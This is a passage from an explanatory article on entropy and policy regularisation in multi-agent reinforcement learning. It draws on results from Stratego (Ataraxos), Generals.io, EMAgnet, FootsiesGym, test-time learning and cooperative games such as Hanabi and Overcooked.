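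Ataraxos uses separate networks to arrange the pieces and to move them. The arrangement network gets an entropy bonus. The movement network is penalised for diverging from a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then picks one of its legal moves at random. A uniform choice among all legal moves would instead favour pieces with many moves available. The weights on both terms fall as a power of training time. The program stayed weak when the team lowered the weights too slowly. Lowering them too fast brought quick improvement at first, but the program's play then lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit. In tests with three seeds, removing the schedule for either the regularisation or the learning rate changed performance materially.

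Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history, by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt and had three weeks to find weaknesses in it. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, and used about a thirtieth as many games. The two programs have never played each other because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer runs.

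Before each move, Ataraxos also searches. It samples likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out each candidate move, and then applies one step of magnetic mirror descent to the policy for that decision alone. The two penalties have different effects at this stage:

| Method of choosing a move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Trained network, no search | 2095 |
| Search with both penalties | 2218 |
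| Search without the pull towards the reference | 2174 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the trained policy | 1733 |

The uncertainty ranges of the second and third rows overlap, but removing the penalty for leaving the trained policy makes search far worse than no search, because the program then plays an almost exact best response to estimates that assume its opponent plays as it does. The match used weights of 0.02 on this penalty and 0.002 on the other, which makes w about 0.91, so most of the weight stays on what the network learned in training.

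A simpler method has worked in another large game, Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two armies fight on a partly hidden map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program using PPO with a plain entropy bonus, no term for divergence from the previous policy and no pool of past opponents. The program finished first in ten consecutive weekly rankings and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

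Straka and colleagues also compared three combinations of schedules for the learning rate and entropy weight, and all three reached similar strength. They suspect that a schedule's range matters more than its shape, but the evidence is weak because they ran each combination only once. Their result doesn't contradict the Stratego tests, which removed the schedules altogether.

Averaging has meanwhile returned in a form that takes little computation. Straka and colleagues kept a moving average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates and deployed that instead of the latest network. From the 4,000th update on, the averaged network was stronger at every checkpoint of three large runs, by 65 Elo points on average. Sokota and Vinitsky's team found that parameter averaging gave similar or better strength and less variation between seeds. Averaging parameters isn't the same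 as averaging strategies, and neither team has a theory of why it works. Straka and colleagues guess that the average retains useful behaviour against opponents that self-play no longer produces.

### A reference that follows the player

An entropy bonus makes a policy give some probability to every available action, including useless ones. Suppose one action is good and 99 others have payoffs 1 lower. At τ = 0.2, each bad action has only e^(−5) times the probability of the good one, but the player still chooses a bad action 40 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.1, this falls to less than half a per cent, but a player at that temperature may also stop mixing between good actions before it finds the right proportions.

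*EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the reference a moving average of the network's own parameters. As the network's probability of choosing a useless action falls, the reference's probability gradually falls too, so the penalty can keep its full strength until the end of training. The reference changes after every update, whereas R-NaD changes its reference in separate stages.

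Experiments compared EMAgnet with PPO under two falling schedules for the entropy weight, using 24 seeds per game. EMAgnet was less exploitable in two of three small games, Kuhn poker and four-card Goofspiel. In the third, a biased rock-paper-scissors, all the methods did about equally well. After each game was given a "forfeit" action, whose result is always worse than any other, EMAgnet had the advantage in rock-paper-scissors as well.

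In the hardest versions, players had to steer across a grid to select each action, and most routes ended in a forfeit. EMAgnet solved the rock-paper-scissors version within 2 million steps. PPO with a linear schedule for its entropy weight made no progress for about 7 million steps, and with a power-law schedule it never reached low exploitability. PPO kept forfeiting while the entropy weight was high, and once the weight was low enough to stop that, the policy settled close to a single action. These games were designed to contain many useless strategies, so the problem is especially severe in them.

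The advantage carried over only partly to a fighting game. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), who also worked on EMAgnet, trained four methods with five seeds each on a two-dimensional duel where attacks, blocks and movement counter one another. They measured exploitability by training new opponents to beat each method. PPO with a falling entropy weight and PPO with a fixed one were about equally exploitable. EMAgnet beat both versions of PPO in direct matches but was the most exploitable method, so its direct-match results were a misleading guide to how it would fare against an opponent trained to beat it.

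The fourth method, prioritised fictitious self-play, keeps past versions of the network and trains the current one more often against those it loses to. It had a positive score against all the others, and was significantly less exploitable than EMAgnet, but not than PPO. It therefore did at least as well as the regularised methods. This ranking is provisional, because McDonald and colleagues tuned all four methods only roughly, and the opponents trained to measure exploitability can miss weaknesses.

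The same game shows a limit of entropy as a means of exploration, because randomising each action separately rarely produces a long, specific sequence. One special attack requires holding the attack button for 15 consecutive steps and then releasing it in a particular direction. A player who chooses uniformly at random completes the sequence about once in 100,000 attempts. Only PPO with a fixed entropy weight found the attack, and it did not learn to use it for long. More entropy might even make the attack harder to learn, since a player who already knows it must avoid a random slip 15 times in a row.

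### Learning during the game

Ataraxos makes one update before each move. Kubicek and colleagues tried training a temporary copy of the network on the rest of the current game for as long as time allows. This is risky because the program assumes its opponent has so far played according to the trained policy.

Suppose the opponent in matching pennies has already chosen, and the trained policy implies that the choice was heads with probability 0.51. Heads is worth 0.04 more than tails to a player who wants to match. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.2, the player chooses heads with probability 0.55. If this policy becomes the next reference, as in R-NaD, each repetition strengthens the preference, and after 20 of them the probability is 0.98. An opponent who played tails would win nearly every time. During full training, the opponent would have adapted and weakened this preference, but here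 the opponent's move is fixed.

Kubicek and colleagues proved that a fixed reference limits the damage. If the trained strategies have exploitability ε and serve as the reference, then solving the regularised game to convergence gives strategies with exploitability at most

ε + R√(4ε/τ),

where R measures the size of the payoffs. With R = 1 and τ = 0.2, the bound is 0.063 for ε = 0.0002 but 0.65 for ε = 0.02, so it is informative only if the trained policy is already very good. It also applies to the whole game, and re-solving one part at a time can exceed it. In their experiments on matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the fixed reference kept play near equilibrium, while the moving one drifted towards an exploitable best response.

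They also tested a safer method that lets the opponent hypothetically choose to have played differently earlier. In small games, extra learning greatly improved weak policies but sometimes made the strongest ones slightly worse. In large games, all their methods gained more than the single-step update that Ataraxos uses. In Battleship, the program won over 80 per cent of games against an opponent without test-time learning.

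### Teams

Players on the same team have no reason to be unpredictable to each other, so entropy affects them differently. In 2023, Jiarong Liu and colleagues published HASAC, a multi-agent version of soft actor–critic, and proved that it makes a team's policies converge to a QRE. There may be several QREs, as in the coordination games described earlier, so two teams trained separately may learn incompatible conventions.

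*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which two teammates each choose A, B or C. Both receive 2 if they both choose A or both choose B, −2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either chooses C. A pair that has trained together earns 2, but a player from an "A" pair who joins one from a "B" pair gets −2, so C is the sensible choice with an unfamiliar partner.

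High entropy leads the players there. By symmetry, one QRE gives A and B equal probability. A calculation like the one for the two-action coordination game shows that this QRE becomes stable above τ ≈ 1.10, and Forkel and colleagues found experimentally that the threshold is between 1.0 and 1.2. At τ = 1.10 the players choose C only 45 per cent of the time and earn about 0.70. If they always play their most likely action after training, they choose C every time and earn 1 with any partner trained the same way.

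Forkel and colleagues proved that every cooperative game has a threshold entropy weight above which exact training, with a separate set of probabilities for each history, reaches the same policy from any starting point. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, players trained separately using PPO with an entropy weight of 0.05 cooperated almost perfectly, and better than players trained with earlier methods designed for that purpose. In the cooking game Overcooked, raising the weight to as much as 0.5 could improve cooperation between separately trained players, whereas earlier work had used at most 0.1. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, a weight high enough to make all the separately trained players settle on the same policy produced very poor play.

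The theorem applies to the usual entropy bonus in PPO, which counts only the entropy of the current choice. It fails for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which also rewards future entropy. Suppose two teammates each choose the left or right door. If they choose the same door, they enter a room where each has four equally good actions; otherwise the game ends. Entropy is the only reward, so at temperature τ reaching a room is worth 2τ log 4, or about 2.77τ, counting both players. A coordination game has two stable conventions whenever the temperature is below half the value of matching. Here half the value is about 1.39τ, which exceeds τ at every temperature because the value of matching rises in proportion to τ. Both conventions therefore survive however high the temperature is, and two teams trained separately can still learn to use different doors.
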